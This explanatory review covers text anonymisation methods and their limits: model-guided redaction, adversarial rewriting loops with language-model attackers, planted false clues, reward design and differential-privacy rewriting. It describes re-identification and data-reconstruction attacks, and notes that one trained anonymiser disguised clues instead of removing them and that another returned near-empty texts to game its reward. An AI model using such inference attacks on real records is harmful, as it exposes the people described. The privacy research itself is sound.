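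A biography counted as re-identified if any of four attackers ranked the right profile first. One attacker matched words, as a search engine does. The other three were neural models built like the redacting model, but with a different document encoder, a different profile encoder or both.

Removing every name, place and organisation hid 27.3% of the words, and the attackers still identified 79.7% of the people. Removing every word that also appeared in the person's profile left 31.9% identifiable. The word-matching attacker alone would have made the redaction look much safer, since it identified 74.9% of people from the original texts but only 4.3% after the names were removed. In preliminary trials by Morris and colleagues, human readers found even lightly masked biographies nearly impossible to identify. A clinic that tests its notes with a search engine or a few colleagues could therefore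 badly underestimate the risk.

They compared their method with two simple ones. One masks the rarest words first. The other masks the words that appear in the person's profile, then the rarest remaining words. The table gives the share of words each method had to mask.

| Re-identified | Rarest words | Profile words, then rarest | Re-identification model |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | 58.5% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
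| about 5% or less | 71.4% | 67.3% | 35.9% |
| below 1% | 82.2% | 74.7% | 43.5% |

The method's advantage over masking profile words is modest at the weakest level of protection and large at the stricter ones. Once the obvious words are gone, rarity is a poor guide to what still identifies someone, and the simple methods remove most of the remaining text. The researchers also compared the compressed file sizes of the texts as a rough measure of lost information. At a re-identification rate of about 5%, their method lost 29.5% and the profile-word method lost 70.4%. They did not test whether the redacted biographies were still useful for any particular task.

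At a similar level of masking, the model hid fewer nouns and numbers than the profile-word method, and more adjectives and pronouns. In one biography it hid "American" and also the "an" before it, which gives a clue to the next word but which few annotators would mark. In the biography of the fencer Madoko Hisagae it hid "She" and "women's", after which the model's best guess was a male Olympic fencer. For the sculptor Tim Tolkien it hid "English", and then "Cradley Heath, West Midlands", which also places him in England.

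At the strictest setting, the attackers identified none of the 1,000 people, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The result applies only to these four attackers, working only from the profiles. The *Wikipedia* data has one short text per person, and the amount of masking needed will differ elsewhere. In *DIRI*'s (2024) clinical test, a model still identified over 9% of patients after a detector had masked more than 20% of the text.

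### Why hiding a person from one model is not enough

The most important result for anyone who wants to use the method is at K = 1, where the search continues on each text until the redacting model no longer ranks the right person first. Another model, trained on the same biographies and profiles but with different document and profile encoders, still identified 60.5% of the people from the redacted texts.

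The cause is the stopping rule. The search ends as soon as a mask makes one model wrong, when most of the evidence may still be in the text. The search also tends to mask the words on which this model depends most. Morris and colleagues ran it with TextAttack, a software library for finding small changes that make a language model fail, and such changes often exploit the peculiarities of one model.

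In the Skerrin example, suppose a second model has learned to compare ages exactly. It gives Tolley 4 points for "52" and the teacher 1, and gives both women 1 point for osteoporosis. On the redacted note Tolley scores 5, the teacher 2 and the others 0, so the second model gives Tolley a probability of 93%. The first model treated 52 and 58 as much the same, so its search stopped without hiding the age.

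*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes the same problem in software that disguises a writer's style. Edits chosen with one classifier often fail against others, and even against the same one after retraining. A clinic therefore cannot treat the redacting model's failure to identify anyone as evidence of safety.

There are two ways to make the mask more robust. The first is to raise K, which makes the search continue past its first success. On the Skerrin note, K = 2 would make it hide "52" next, after which the second model would give Tolley and the teacher 32% each. Morris and colleagues reached the low re-identification rates in their table by raising K. A larger K still only adds a safety margin on one model's ranking, and when they redacted with K = 8, another model ranked some of the right people first.

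The other way is to search with several models at once and stop only when all of them are wrong. This covers clues that one model misses and another uses. *Avengers Ensemble!* proposes it for disguising style, whereas Morris and colleagues used several models only for testing. Searching with several models multiplies the computation needed, and an attacker may still use a clue that none of them has learned. The test also needs a separate model, because the ones that guided the search will fail by design. This held-out attacker should differ in more than its encoder. One trained on other data, or able to look things up, would be a harder test than any in the Wikipedia experiment.

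The stopping rule has another weakness, which a larger K does not remove. The search stops as soon as the true person falls out of the top K, so that person will often rank K + 1 or just below. An attacker who has the same model and knows K could guess whoever ranks K + 1. This works in the Skerrin example, where Tolley ranks second. Cumby and Ghani stated that their method assumes an attacker who knows neither the classifier nor the procedure. Anyone using this kind of redaction should therefore keep the model and K private, or vary K from document to document.

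### Limits set by the profiles and the candidate list

The method requires collecting profiles instead of marking documents, and it can hide only details that help match a document to a profile. Hospitals already hold a lot of information about each patient, so Morris and colleagues expect the method to suit medicine. It is less suited to interview transcripts or customer messages, because the organisation may know little about the speaker and nothing about the other people the speaker mentions. Even a hospital's profiles leave out things that outsiders know, so the neighbour who saw the ambulance on 3 March would still recognise Tolley in the redacted note.

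The protection also depends on who is on the list. In Cumby and Ghani's experiment with posts from online discussion groups, the software removed words such as "dogma" and "philosopher" to make a post from an atheism group look as if it came from the next most likely group, which was about Christianity. It left "faith" and "christianity", since both groups use them, and removed them only when the post had to be confusable with a wider set of groups. Similarly, if the clinic added another vet in her early fifties to its list, the search could leave more of Tolley's note readable. An attacker with a shorter list, or a list of different people, would find it easier to identify Tolley than one using the clinic's list.

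Wikipedia biographies are also an unusual test. The two encoders were pretrained on text that included Wikipedia, so they may have memorised facts about some of the people. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely, because biographies were a tiny part of that text and the models identified nobody before re-identification training. The second reason is weak, because before that training the two encoders' lists of numbers have no common meaning, and the score would be close to zero whatever the models had memorised. If they had memorised such facts, the experiment overstates how easily an attacker could identify a patient from a private note. Biographies of similar people also tend to follow one template, which the model may have used.

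Masks can leak information. The hockey player Jack Leswick played for the Chicago Black Hawks, and masking each word of the team's name separately reveals that it has three words, which rules out the 20 teams in the league with two-word names. The attackers identified some people from texts with at least 95% of the words masked, apparently with the help of punctuation and the number of masks. Morris and colleagues suggest joining neighbouring masks into one placeholder, which would remove some of these clues, but they did not test it.

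### Later systems that use an attacker's score

The closest successor is the CRISES Research Group's *Privacy Enhancement for Text via Risk-oriented Explainability (PETRE)* (Manzanares-Salor and Sánchez, 2025). PETRE starts from a text that a person or another tool has already anonymised, so a clinic can run an ordinary detector and then use PETRE to find what the detector missed. It masks further terms until the re-identification model no longer ranks the right person among the top k − 1, so its k = 2 corresponds to K = 1 in the work of Morris and colleagues.

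PETRE masks whole names and noun phrases instead of single words, and by default hides every occurrence of a term at once. It chooses terms with Shapley values, which estimate how much each term contributes to re-identification on average across different combinations with the others. This can reveal terms that matter only in combination, which a search that hides one term at a time may overlook. But by the developers' account, a greedy choice is less than 5% worse and takes five minutes instead of three hours.

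The published code comes with 553 Wikipedia biographies and the 127 test judgments from the court benchmark. Its biography files allow training the re-identification model on the rest of each person's Wikipedia article, the text that needs protecting, or both. Training on the text that needs protecting simulates a very strong attacker, roughly someone who holds the original, and should lead to more masking. It also solves part of the profile problem, because the clinic needs no outside information about Tolley to train a model that recognises her note.

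All of these methods run a new search for each document, but a model can instead learn to pick the words directly. *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction* (2025) trains a neural network to rank words by how much hiding them makes two groups of texts harder to tell apart. Hiding 20–30% of the words brought ε, its measure of the remaining difference, close to zero, compared with almost 80% for an earlier method. Because the test compares groups of texts, it does not show how well the ranking would protect a single patient. *AgentDoxx* trains a small language model on records of actual web-search attacks to find revealing spans. Masking those spans lowered the attackers' mean accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% after removing named entities.

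### Rewarding a model for defeating an attacker

Reinforcement learning also uses an attacker's score, but uses it to train the anonymiser. The anonymiser produces several versions of a text, an attacker model scores each one, and training makes the better versions more likely. The two systems described here rewrite text instead of masking spans, but how they reward a rewrite also matters for redaction.

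Both systems protect personal attributes such as age and occupation. *AgentStealth* (2025) gives a privacy reward of 1 if a copy of the model, acting as the attacker, fails to recover the true value of an attribute, and 0 if it succeeds. *GRASP* instead penalises every confident guess, right or wrong. If the attacker makes a confident guess about |P′| of |P| attributes with an average confidence c, the privacy reward is

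> 0.7 × (1 − |P′|/|P|) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

If the attacker guesses two of eight attributes with an average confidence of 0.8, the reward is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585. If a slightly vaguer text lowers the confidence to 0.5, the reward rises to 0.675, although the attacker still guesses both attributes. Without the confidence term, the two versions would earn the same reward, and the anonymiser would learn nothing from comparing them. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, who developed GRASP, removed that term, the trained model left the texts almost as revealing as the originals.

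Whether a reward penalises all confident guesses or only correct ones matters because of the transfer problem. Suppose an anonymiser changes "the only vet on the island" to "the woman the island's farmers call at night when a cow is calving". A weak attacker might confidently guess that she is a midwife. If the reward penalised only correct guesses, her job would count as hidden, although a stronger attacker would recover it at once. GRASP's reward penalises any confident guess, so it stays low until the anonymiser removes the clue.

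Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested this by training a version that penalised only correct guesses, then evaluating both versions with GLM-5, a more capable model not used in training. On texts with subtle clues, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the attributes from the correct-only version's rewrites and 37.7% from the full version's. On ordinary texts the difference was under two percentage points. They conclude that the correct-only version had learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. That is plausible, but this version also kept more of the texts' meaning and readability, with a utility score of 0.835 against 0.773, so some of the gap may come from lighter editing.

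An attacker that guesses too freely makes the anonymiser remove too much. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a language model of about eight billion parameters on a local computer as both attacker and anonymiser, so that private text never left the machine. The small attacker kept reporting clues that were not there or hardly mattered, and the anonymiser removed harmless details until only a bland summary remained. Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when unsure did not solve this. Duan and colleagues added a step in which the model checks the reasoning behind each reported clue and rates it as high, medium, low or invalid. The anonymiser acts only on the clues that pass, and stops when none are left. This step relies on the observation that small models are better at checking an inference than at making one. Someone redacting clinic notes with an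 attacker model could do the same check by hand on a sample, asking which fact each masked word reveals and who could use it.

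## Replacing the revealing words or rewriting the text

Once the clinic knows that the words "the only vet" could identify Marian Tolley, it can cover them, make them vaguer, replace them with invented ones, or have a language model rewrite the whole note.

### Five versions of one sentence

| Replacement | How the note might begin | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | [name], [age], [job] on the island of [place], slipped in her kitchen | shows where each detail stood and what kind it was |
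| Generalisation | A professional in her fifties who lives on an island slipped in her kitchen | may still fit only one person |
| Realistic surrogate | Helen Marsh, 52, the only vet on the island of Brannay, slipped in her kitchen | leaves the age and the job as they were |
| False value | Helen Marsh, 34, a teacher on the island of Brannay, slipped in her kitchen | gives researchers a wrong age and job |
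| Full rewrite | A woman in her fifties broke a hip in a fall at home | may drop or change facts that the study needs |

Placeholders add nothing false to the text and let every reader see what is missing, but that includes an attacker. Someone reading the version above would know to look for an islander with a notable job. Masking word by word also reveals how many words each name had, as it did with the hockey team in the Wikipedia experiment.

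Generalisation keeps some true information, so a researcher can still learn that a patient was in her fifties. How vague the wording must be depends on what else stays in the note. A note about "a professional living on an island" could describe thousands of people, but perhaps only one if it also says that she broke her hip on 3 March 2025.

A surrogate is an invented value of the same kind as the one it replaces. Text with surrogates reads naturally, and if the detector misses a real name, that name does not stand out as it would among placeholders. The software has to use the same surrogate for every mention of a person. If it keeps a table linking surrogates to originals, anyone who gets the table can undo the anonymisation.

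The only difference between a surrogate and a false value is whether a reader might rely on the detail. An invented name does no harm in a study of fractures, but a false age does, because osteoporosis at 34 means something different from osteoporosis at 52.

A full rewrite can remove clues that are spread over several phrases. It is also the hardest method to check, since a reviewer has to compare the whole text with the original instead of going through a list of masked spans.

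One small experiment compares placeholders with surrogates directly. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that replaces personal details in a user's questions to a chatbot and puts the real ones back into the answer. Jathanna took 100 synthetic questions containing 196 personal details, told the language model Claude Haiku what kinds of detail the software had replaced, and asked it to recover the originals. The model recovered none from the surrogate versions and three (1.5%), one name and two places, from versions in which Presidio had inserted placeholders. The surrogate versions also stayed closer to the original wording, with a similarity score of 94.9% against 81.6%.

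Jathanna's explanation is that a placeholder shows the attacker where to guess, while a surrogate looks like ordinary text. This is plausible, but the test can hardly confirm it. If both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the same method about a quarter of the time. Presidio also doesn't look for street addresses, postal codes or organisations, so its versions may have contained more clues. Jathanna also argues that no stronger model could do better, because a random surrogate has no connection with the original. That is true of the surrogate, but the words around it can still identify the original. If the note on "Brannay" also mentioned Skerrin's well-known lighthouse, an attacker could work out the real island.

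### Adversarial anonymisation, round by round

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who writes online about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a named-entity recogniser finds nothing to remove. A language model can nevertheless work out that the writer lived in Glendale, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, uses this ability to find out what needs changing:

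1. An attacker model reads the text, guesses each personal attribute on a fixed list and explains its reasoning.
2. An anonymiser model receives the text with these guesses and removes, generalises or rewords the passages that led to them.
3. The attacker model reads the new version, and the process repeats until it can no longer infer anything on the list or a set number of rounds is over.

Neither model gets the earlier versions, so the attacker is in the same position as an outsider who has only the current text.

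In the Skerrin note, for example, the clinic has already replaced the name with "the patient", and the list might contain her job, home and exact age.

| Round | Attacker's guesses | Text after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vet; Skerrin; 52 | The patient, in her fifties, looks after animals on a small island. She slipped in her kitchen on 3 March 2025 … |
| 2 | vet, from "looks after animals" | The patient, in her fifties, has a professional job in a rural area. She slipped in her kitchen on 3 March 2025 … |
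| 3 | none | unchanged |

A second round of editing can remove weaker clues that the first round leaves behind. Staab and colleagues show this with a real comment. The first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, but the attacker still inferred it from subtler wording. After the second round, the attacker could no longer infer it.

They tested 13 language models as anonymisers on comments by 426 Reddit users. Human labellers had recorded up to eight attributes for each user: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4, acting as the attacker, guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial tool Azure Language had masked them. When GPT-4 was also the anonymiser, it guessed 45.3% after three rounds of anonymisation and 41.6% after five. The open model Llama 3.1 70B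 anonymised almost as well as GPT-4, and even small models that run on local machines did better than Azure.

Much of the improvement comes from the attacker's feedback. Comments rewritten by GPT-4 were less private after five rounds without this feedback than after two rounds with it.

The average also combines different results for city and country. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure, but still named the right country in 46.1%. A country alone rarely identifies anyone. Some correct guesses rest on stereotypes rather than evidence in the text. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, the attacker will guess that the writer is a woman even when every reference to her sex is gone. Staab and colleagues leave open whether her sex then counts as anonymised.

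Fifty people rated 200 anonymised synthetic texts, half from Azure and half from the first three rounds with GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's versions scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, while Azure's scored 0.38 and 0.47. Most raters would have used the anonymised version in an online conversation for 93% of GPT-4's texts and 37% of Azure's. GPT-4's score for preserving meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

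A weakness of the accuracy figures is that GPT-4 was the attacker both in guiding the rewriting and in the final test, so 41.6% is not the result of a held-out attack. Staab and colleagues did check other final attackers, however, and considered the results representative. They also accept that masking may suit court documents and patient records better, because knowing that nothing else has changed can matter more there than readability.

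### Planting false clues

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop but adds misleading clues. The anonymiser is given a wrong value for the attribute, for example a low income for a writer with a middle income, and asked to rewrite the text so that a reader would infer that value. The loop stops as soon as the attacker model guesses wrongly.

IncogniText lowered the attacker's accuracy on 525 synthetic conversations from 71.2% to 7.2%, in 1.3 rounds on average. The ordinary loop, rerun for comparison, lowered it to 43.2% in 1.9 rounds. The 7.2% overstates IncogniText's protection, because the small model Phi-3-small both rewrote the texts and attacked them in that run. When other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small correctly guessed 13.5% to 15.4% of the attributes, still far below the ordinary loop's 43.2%.

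A language model scored the usefulness of IncogniText's output at 92.2 out of 100, against 98.8 for the ordinary loop, because it counted the planted clues as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those clues in the text. That may justify the clues for someone posting on Reddit under a pseudonym, but not for a hospital that shares notes for research.

Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, object to false clues even on social media. In their example, a post about being blessed with a first baby suggests that the writer is 25 to 30. If the anonymiser removes "first baby", the range widens to perhaps 25 to 40 and the attacker is less sure. If it moves the birth to the writer's "senior mid-term examination", the attacker becomes confident that the writer is about 21. Both edits hide the true age, but the second may lead an advertiser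 or employer to act on a wrong one.

They therefore measure the attacker's accuracy and its confidence separately, as a gain over what the topic of the conversation already suggests:

> accuracy gain = H + log₂(accuracy)
>
> confidence gain = H + log₂(average confidence)

H is −log₂ of the probability of the attribute's most common value, given the topic. If an attribute has two equally common values, H is 1 bit. Invented figures illustrate how the measures distinguish hiding from deceiving.

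| Text | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy gain | Confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Clue removed | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| False clue added | 10% | 90% | −2.32 | 0.85 |

Planting a false clue gives the attacker the lowest accuracy, so an ordinary test would rate it best. But an attacker who learns that the tool always plants the opposite value can reverse every guess and be right 90% of the time. Paudel and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the method. IncogniText can choose the false value at random, which makes the guesses harder to reverse when an attribute has many values but doesn't help when it has only two.

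In their experiment, three language models rewrote synthetic Reddit conversations under two instructions, either to hide an attribute or to mislead the attacker about it. When the models had to hide it, the attacker's accuracy and confidence both fell. When Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 had to mislead, accuracy fell further but confidence mostly did not. The confidence figures are rough because the attacker model reports them itself. Still, they suggest that a model told to hide a fact will usually not invent a substitute, so anyone using such a tool should check whether its instructions ask for one.

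Paudel and colleagues also replaced the loop with a single prompt telling the model to keep checking and revising its own draft. They found no significant difference in privacy or usefulness, but the loop used nearly five times as many tokens.

### A separate judge for usefulness

The basic loop does not account for how the text will be used, so it may remove a fact that a study needs. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) adds a second judge to address this. Its system, RUPTA, must be given both the identity of the person the text is about and the fact to preserve.

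The privacy judge is a language model that makes K guesses at the person's identity. The text scores 3 if the right name is the third guess, and K + 1, the top score, if the name is not among the guesses. The utility judge rates how confidently the fact to be kept can still be inferred from the text. In these experiments, that fact was the person's occupation. The anonymiser edits only for privacy until the text reaches the top score, then tries to recover usefulness without lowering the privacy score. For the Skerrin note, the fact to keep would be the hip fracture, and later edits might restore "broke her left hip" where an earlier edit had left only "was injured".

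Yang and colleagues compared the methods on celebrity biographies and Reddit comments, using GPT-4 in each loop. The table gives the attacker's success rate and the accuracy of an occupation classifier.

| Method | Biographies: attacker succeeds | Biographies: occupation recognised | Reddit: attacker succeeds | Reddit: occupation recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
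| Azure | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA protected people about as well as the basic loop and kept more of the occupations. This is partly because only RUPTA was given the fact to keep, but an organisation sharing data usually knows which fact that is. More than half of the celebrities remained identifiable, and on Reddit anonymisation raised privacy by 14 points but cut the classifier's accuracy by over a third.

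### Training a small model to do it locally

If the clinic sends its notes to an outside company's model for anonymisation, it has already disclosed them. Duan and colleagues avoided this by running both roles on a small local model, and they added a check to stop it from removing too much. Another solution is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) had GPT-4o run the adversarial loop on synthetic comments by 275 invented people. They kept every version of each text with the attacker's guesses and a usefulness score. They used these records to train a model of about eight billion parameters to rewrite texts so that they were more private and no less useful, to guess attributes, and to score usefulness. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO),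 which makes the model more likely to produce the better of two versions of a text. The finished system, SEAL, alternates between rewriting a text and attacking its own rewrite. Because GPT-4o processed only synthetic comments, a clinic can use SEAL without sending out real notes.

DPO can teach only preferences among rewrites that GPT-4o happened to produce. *GRASP* (August 2026) starts from the same records but replaces this step with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight versions of each training text and a frozen copy of it scores them. The score combines the privacy reward described earlier with a utility score:

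> reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility
>
> reward = −1 if utility is below 0.55, or if the rewrite has less than half or more than twice as many words as the original

Suppose one rewrite scores 0.585 for privacy and 0.80 for utility, a total of 0.61. A vaguer one scores 0.675 and 0.60, a total of 0.67, so training favours it. A still vaguer version with a utility of 0.50 falls below the minimum and gets −1, however private it is. Because utility has so little weight in the total, this minimum is mostly what keeps the text usable. When the developers removed it, the model's rewrites lost more meaning with every round. Without the limit on length, the model learned to return nearly empty texts, which reveal nothing.

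The developers tested the system on comments from invented people who were not in the model's training data, and on a harder set with subtler clues. GLM-5 was again the held-out attacker and also scored usefulness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Ordinary texts: attributes guessed | Usefulness | Hard texts: attributes guessed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
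| Adversarial loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.79 | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

On ordinary texts, GRASP was only slightly better than SEAL at the best balance of privacy and usefulness, and its advantage appeared mainly when both ran for more rounds. On the hard texts, the loops with Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash had marginally better combined scores because they changed the texts less. The usefulness figures average readability, absence of invented content and preserved meaning, so they understate how much meaning is lost. In the most private round on the ordinary set, GRASP's texts scored 0.98 for readability but only 0.42 for preserved meaning.

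The results also vary between attributes. GLM-5 guessed occupation from 58% of the ordinary original texts and 7% of GRASP's best-balanced rewrites, but it guessed income from 56% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. Income seems to follow from the whole way of life that a comment describes, and few single phrases reveal it.

A model of this size costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o. One full round with a self-attack takes 13.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the commercial models. That is slow for a chat application but acceptable for a clinic that processes notes overnight.

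### Facts that are not on the list

All three rounds on the Skerrin note left the date of the accident, "3 March 2025", in the text because the clinic had asked the attacker only about the patient's job, home and age. The neighbour who saw the ambulance would still recognise her, as with the profile-based search.

All the attribute-based loops hide only what someone has told the attacker to look for. Researchers chose the usual eight attributes for profiling the writers of online comments, so the list leaves out events and illnesses. With a prompted loop, the clinic can add "date of the accident" to the list if someone thinks of it. A trained model is harder to change. GRASP's developers say that protecting other attributes, such as health or political views, would require new training records and retraining, and they have not tested the model on anything outside the eight.

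More precise feedback does not solve this. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) asks a language model about one attribute and measures how much attention the model pays to each word before answering. The anonymiser then gets these words and the attacker's reasoning. This helps it change fewer words, but only words that matter for that attribute.

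RUPTA has a language model guess who the text describes. This needs no candidate list and works for celebrities, but the model can name only people covered in its training data. If Marian Tolley's name were removed but "the only vet on the island of Skerrin" remained, a model without web access or a patient register would probably fail to name her, and the text would get the top privacy score. For private individuals, the model would need the clinic's candidate list or a search engine.

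A safer list starts from the people who must not be able to identify the person in the text. For Tolley, a neighbour, a colleague or a local reporter could recognise the date, the ambulance and the crutches, so the list includes them. The open question "what in this text could someone who knows her recognise?" is also worth giving to the attacker model alongside the list.

### Rewriting with differential privacy

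Differential privacy needs neither a list of attributes nor a particular attacker. It limits how much any reader can learn from the output, by adding randomness to the way the software produces it. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output z,

> P(z given x) ≤ e^ε × P(z given x′)

Seeing the output can therefore multiply a reader's odds that the input was x rather than x′ by at most e^ε. With ε = 0, the reader learns nothing about the input from the output. The limit is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

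Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, apply this to one token at a time:

1. The software hides a token and asks an encoder to score every token in its vocabulary as a replacement. The encoder also gets the original sentence, so that the replacement fits.
2. The software clips the scores to a fixed range of width Δ.
3. It divides them by a temperature T = 2Δ/ε and turns them into probabilities with a softmax.
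4. It draws a replacement at random from these probabilities and moves on to the next token.

In their example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow".

The probability of a replacement is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. Changing the sentence can change any score by at most Δ, so it can change the numerator and the sum each by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), which is e^ε.

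This guarantee covers one drawn token, so "kitten" alone reveals only a limited amount about the sentence behind it. But a reader sees all the words, and the limits add up to nε for a text of n tokens. If each of the 29 words in the Skerrin note counts as one token, ε = 1 per token gives a total of 29, which allows a probability ratio of up to e²⁹, or about four trillion.

Suppose the reader knows that the note describes one of the clinic's 200 patients, each equally likely at first. If ε were 1 for the whole note, the probability that the note is Tolley's could rise from 0.5% to at most 1.3%. With a total ε of 29, the guarantee allows the reader to become almost certain that it is hers or his. To bring the total down to 1, the clinic would have to set ε to about 0.03 per word.

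The total is an upper limit on what an attacker can learn. Real attackers may learn much less, but that has to be shown by testing, as with any other rewriting method. By default, the software also copies common words such as "the" and "on", and the proof compares only texts of the same length, so the guarantee hides neither these words nor the text's length.

Small values of ε ruin the text because the vocabulary is so large. After clipping, the best replacement can score at most Δ above any other, so it is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely to be drawn. At ε = 10 that is 148 times, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the best word still has a probability of at most 148/(148 + 49,999), or 0.3%. For an even chance of drawing the best word, ε has to be at least 21.6 per token, or about 630 in total for the Skerrin note.

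The tests on DP-MLM fit this calculation. A classifier correctly identified the sentiment of 95.7% of original sentences. When Meisenbacher and colleagues trained and tested it on rewritten text, its accuracy was 68.5% with ε = 10 per token and 86.2% with ε = 100. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 84.6 to 6.1 at ε = 10.

Other methods add noise to an encoder's representation of the entire text, so that ε applies to the whole document. Frikha and colleagues compared one of these, DP-BART, with their own system. At ε = 1,000 the attacker's accuracy in guessing attributes fell from 71.2% to 27.8%, but the output had lost the meaning of the original. At ε = 2,500 the text was almost unchanged, and the attacker's accuracy was still 62.5%. They tested no values in between, so a more useful setting may exist, but even ε = 1,000 is far too large for the formal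 guarantee to be meaningful.

Values of ε from different methods are comparable only if they refer to the same unit. *Profile-DP* (2026) lists the units for several rewriting methods, and *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) gives typical settings for two of them. The last column of the table shows these settings applied to a 29-word text, with one token per word.

| Method | What ε covers | Settings in tests | Total for 29 words |
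|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MLM | one replaced token | 10 to 250 | 290 to 7,250 |
| DP-Prompt | one generated token | 1.14 to 1.6 | 33 to 46 |
| 1-Diffractor | one word | 0.5 to 3 | 15 to 87 |
| DP-BART | the whole text | 1,000 to 2,500 | 1,000 to 2,500 |

Even the last column is not a fair ranking. 1-Diffractor uses a weaker definition of differential privacy, under which the limit on how easily two words can be told apart grows with their distance in meaning, so it hides "vet" among similar jobs better than among all words. DP-Prompt's guarantee applies when the model draws from its full vocabulary. If it draws only from the most likely words, a word may be possible for one text and impossible for another, and then no value of ε holds. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) likewise argues that, when translation models are trained on conversations, protecting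 each sentence is a weaker guarantee than protecting the whole conversation.

One improvement is to fix the total ε for a document and divide it unevenly, so that "vet" gets a smaller share, and so more noise, than "slipped". Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, compared 180 such set-ups on customer reviews, with totals from 5.2 to 935 per review. For the same total, privacy and usefulness differed significantly depending on how they split the text and divided ε, and no combination was best at both. The value of ε alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular text hides its subject.

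*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) concludes that such weak guarantees achieve "DP in name" while making the text less useful. In its tests, a similar rewriting method without noise protected people almost as well and kept more of the meaning. Adding noise to single words can also leave enough context for a language model to guess the original. In the attack that *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes, the attacker knows the method and its ε, runs it on similar public texts, and shows a language model a few pairs of noisy and original text before asking it to restore the target text. A clinic considering one of these tools should ask for the total ε per document and test the output with this attack before relying on it.

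## Measuring what the anonymised text is still good for

The clinic is sharing the Skerrin note for a study of hip fractures, so the best test of an anonymised version is whether researchers would get the same results from it as from the original. The clinic can rarely run that test because it doesn't do the research itself. Developers use quicker measures instead, but each sometimes gives a useless text a high score.

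### Five measures and their errors

The simplest measure is the share of words masked, which Morris and colleagues used to compare their redaction methods. It counts all words as equally valuable. Hiding "Marian Tolley" and "the only vet on the island of Skerrin" masks 10 of the note's 29 words, or 34%, without making the note less useful for a fracture study, whereas hiding "hip" masks only 3% and makes it useless for that study. The measure also can't be applied to a full rewrite, which has no masked words to count.

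Another measure is how much a text's compressed file size falls after anonymisation. A compression program stores predictable text in less space, so the compressed size roughly indicates how much information a text holds. But unusual names take up a lot of space, so hiding them counts as a large loss even if no researcher needs them. An invented age takes up as much space as the true one, so changing Tolley's age to 34 would show no loss.

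Similarity scores compare the anonymised text with the original. Some, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. Others use a neural model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. "Broke her left hip" and "broke her left wrist" would score highly on the first kind and probably on the second, although the injuries differ. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tested Azure's masking on Reddit-style texts and got a ROUGE score of 0.957 but a readability score of only 0.371. Adversarial anonymisation scored 0.804 and 0.998. Azure still has the higher combined utility score in the paper, 0.833 to 0.789, because word overlap makes up two-thirds of it. With a plain average of the same five measures, Azure scores 0.788 and adversarial anonymisation 0.850.

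Researchers disagree on whether a high BLEU score is good. Shen and colleagues treat it as a sign of utility, whereas *I Am No One* (2026), a paper on disguising a writer's style, uses BLEU to measure privacy, so a low score is better.

Running a real task on both the original and the anonymised texts comes closer to actual use. *Tau-Eval* (2025) defines the loss as the score on the originals minus the score on the anonymised texts. If a program finds the fracture site in 90% of the original notes and 84% of the anonymised ones, the loss is 6 percentage points. The result applies only to that task, and a lot of damage can go undetected if the task is easy. A score can also stay the same while a research finding disappears, which *No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) calls construct loss. For example, a program might still find every hip fracture in notes that give ages only as "50–59", but a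 study could no longer compare women of 51 with women of 58.

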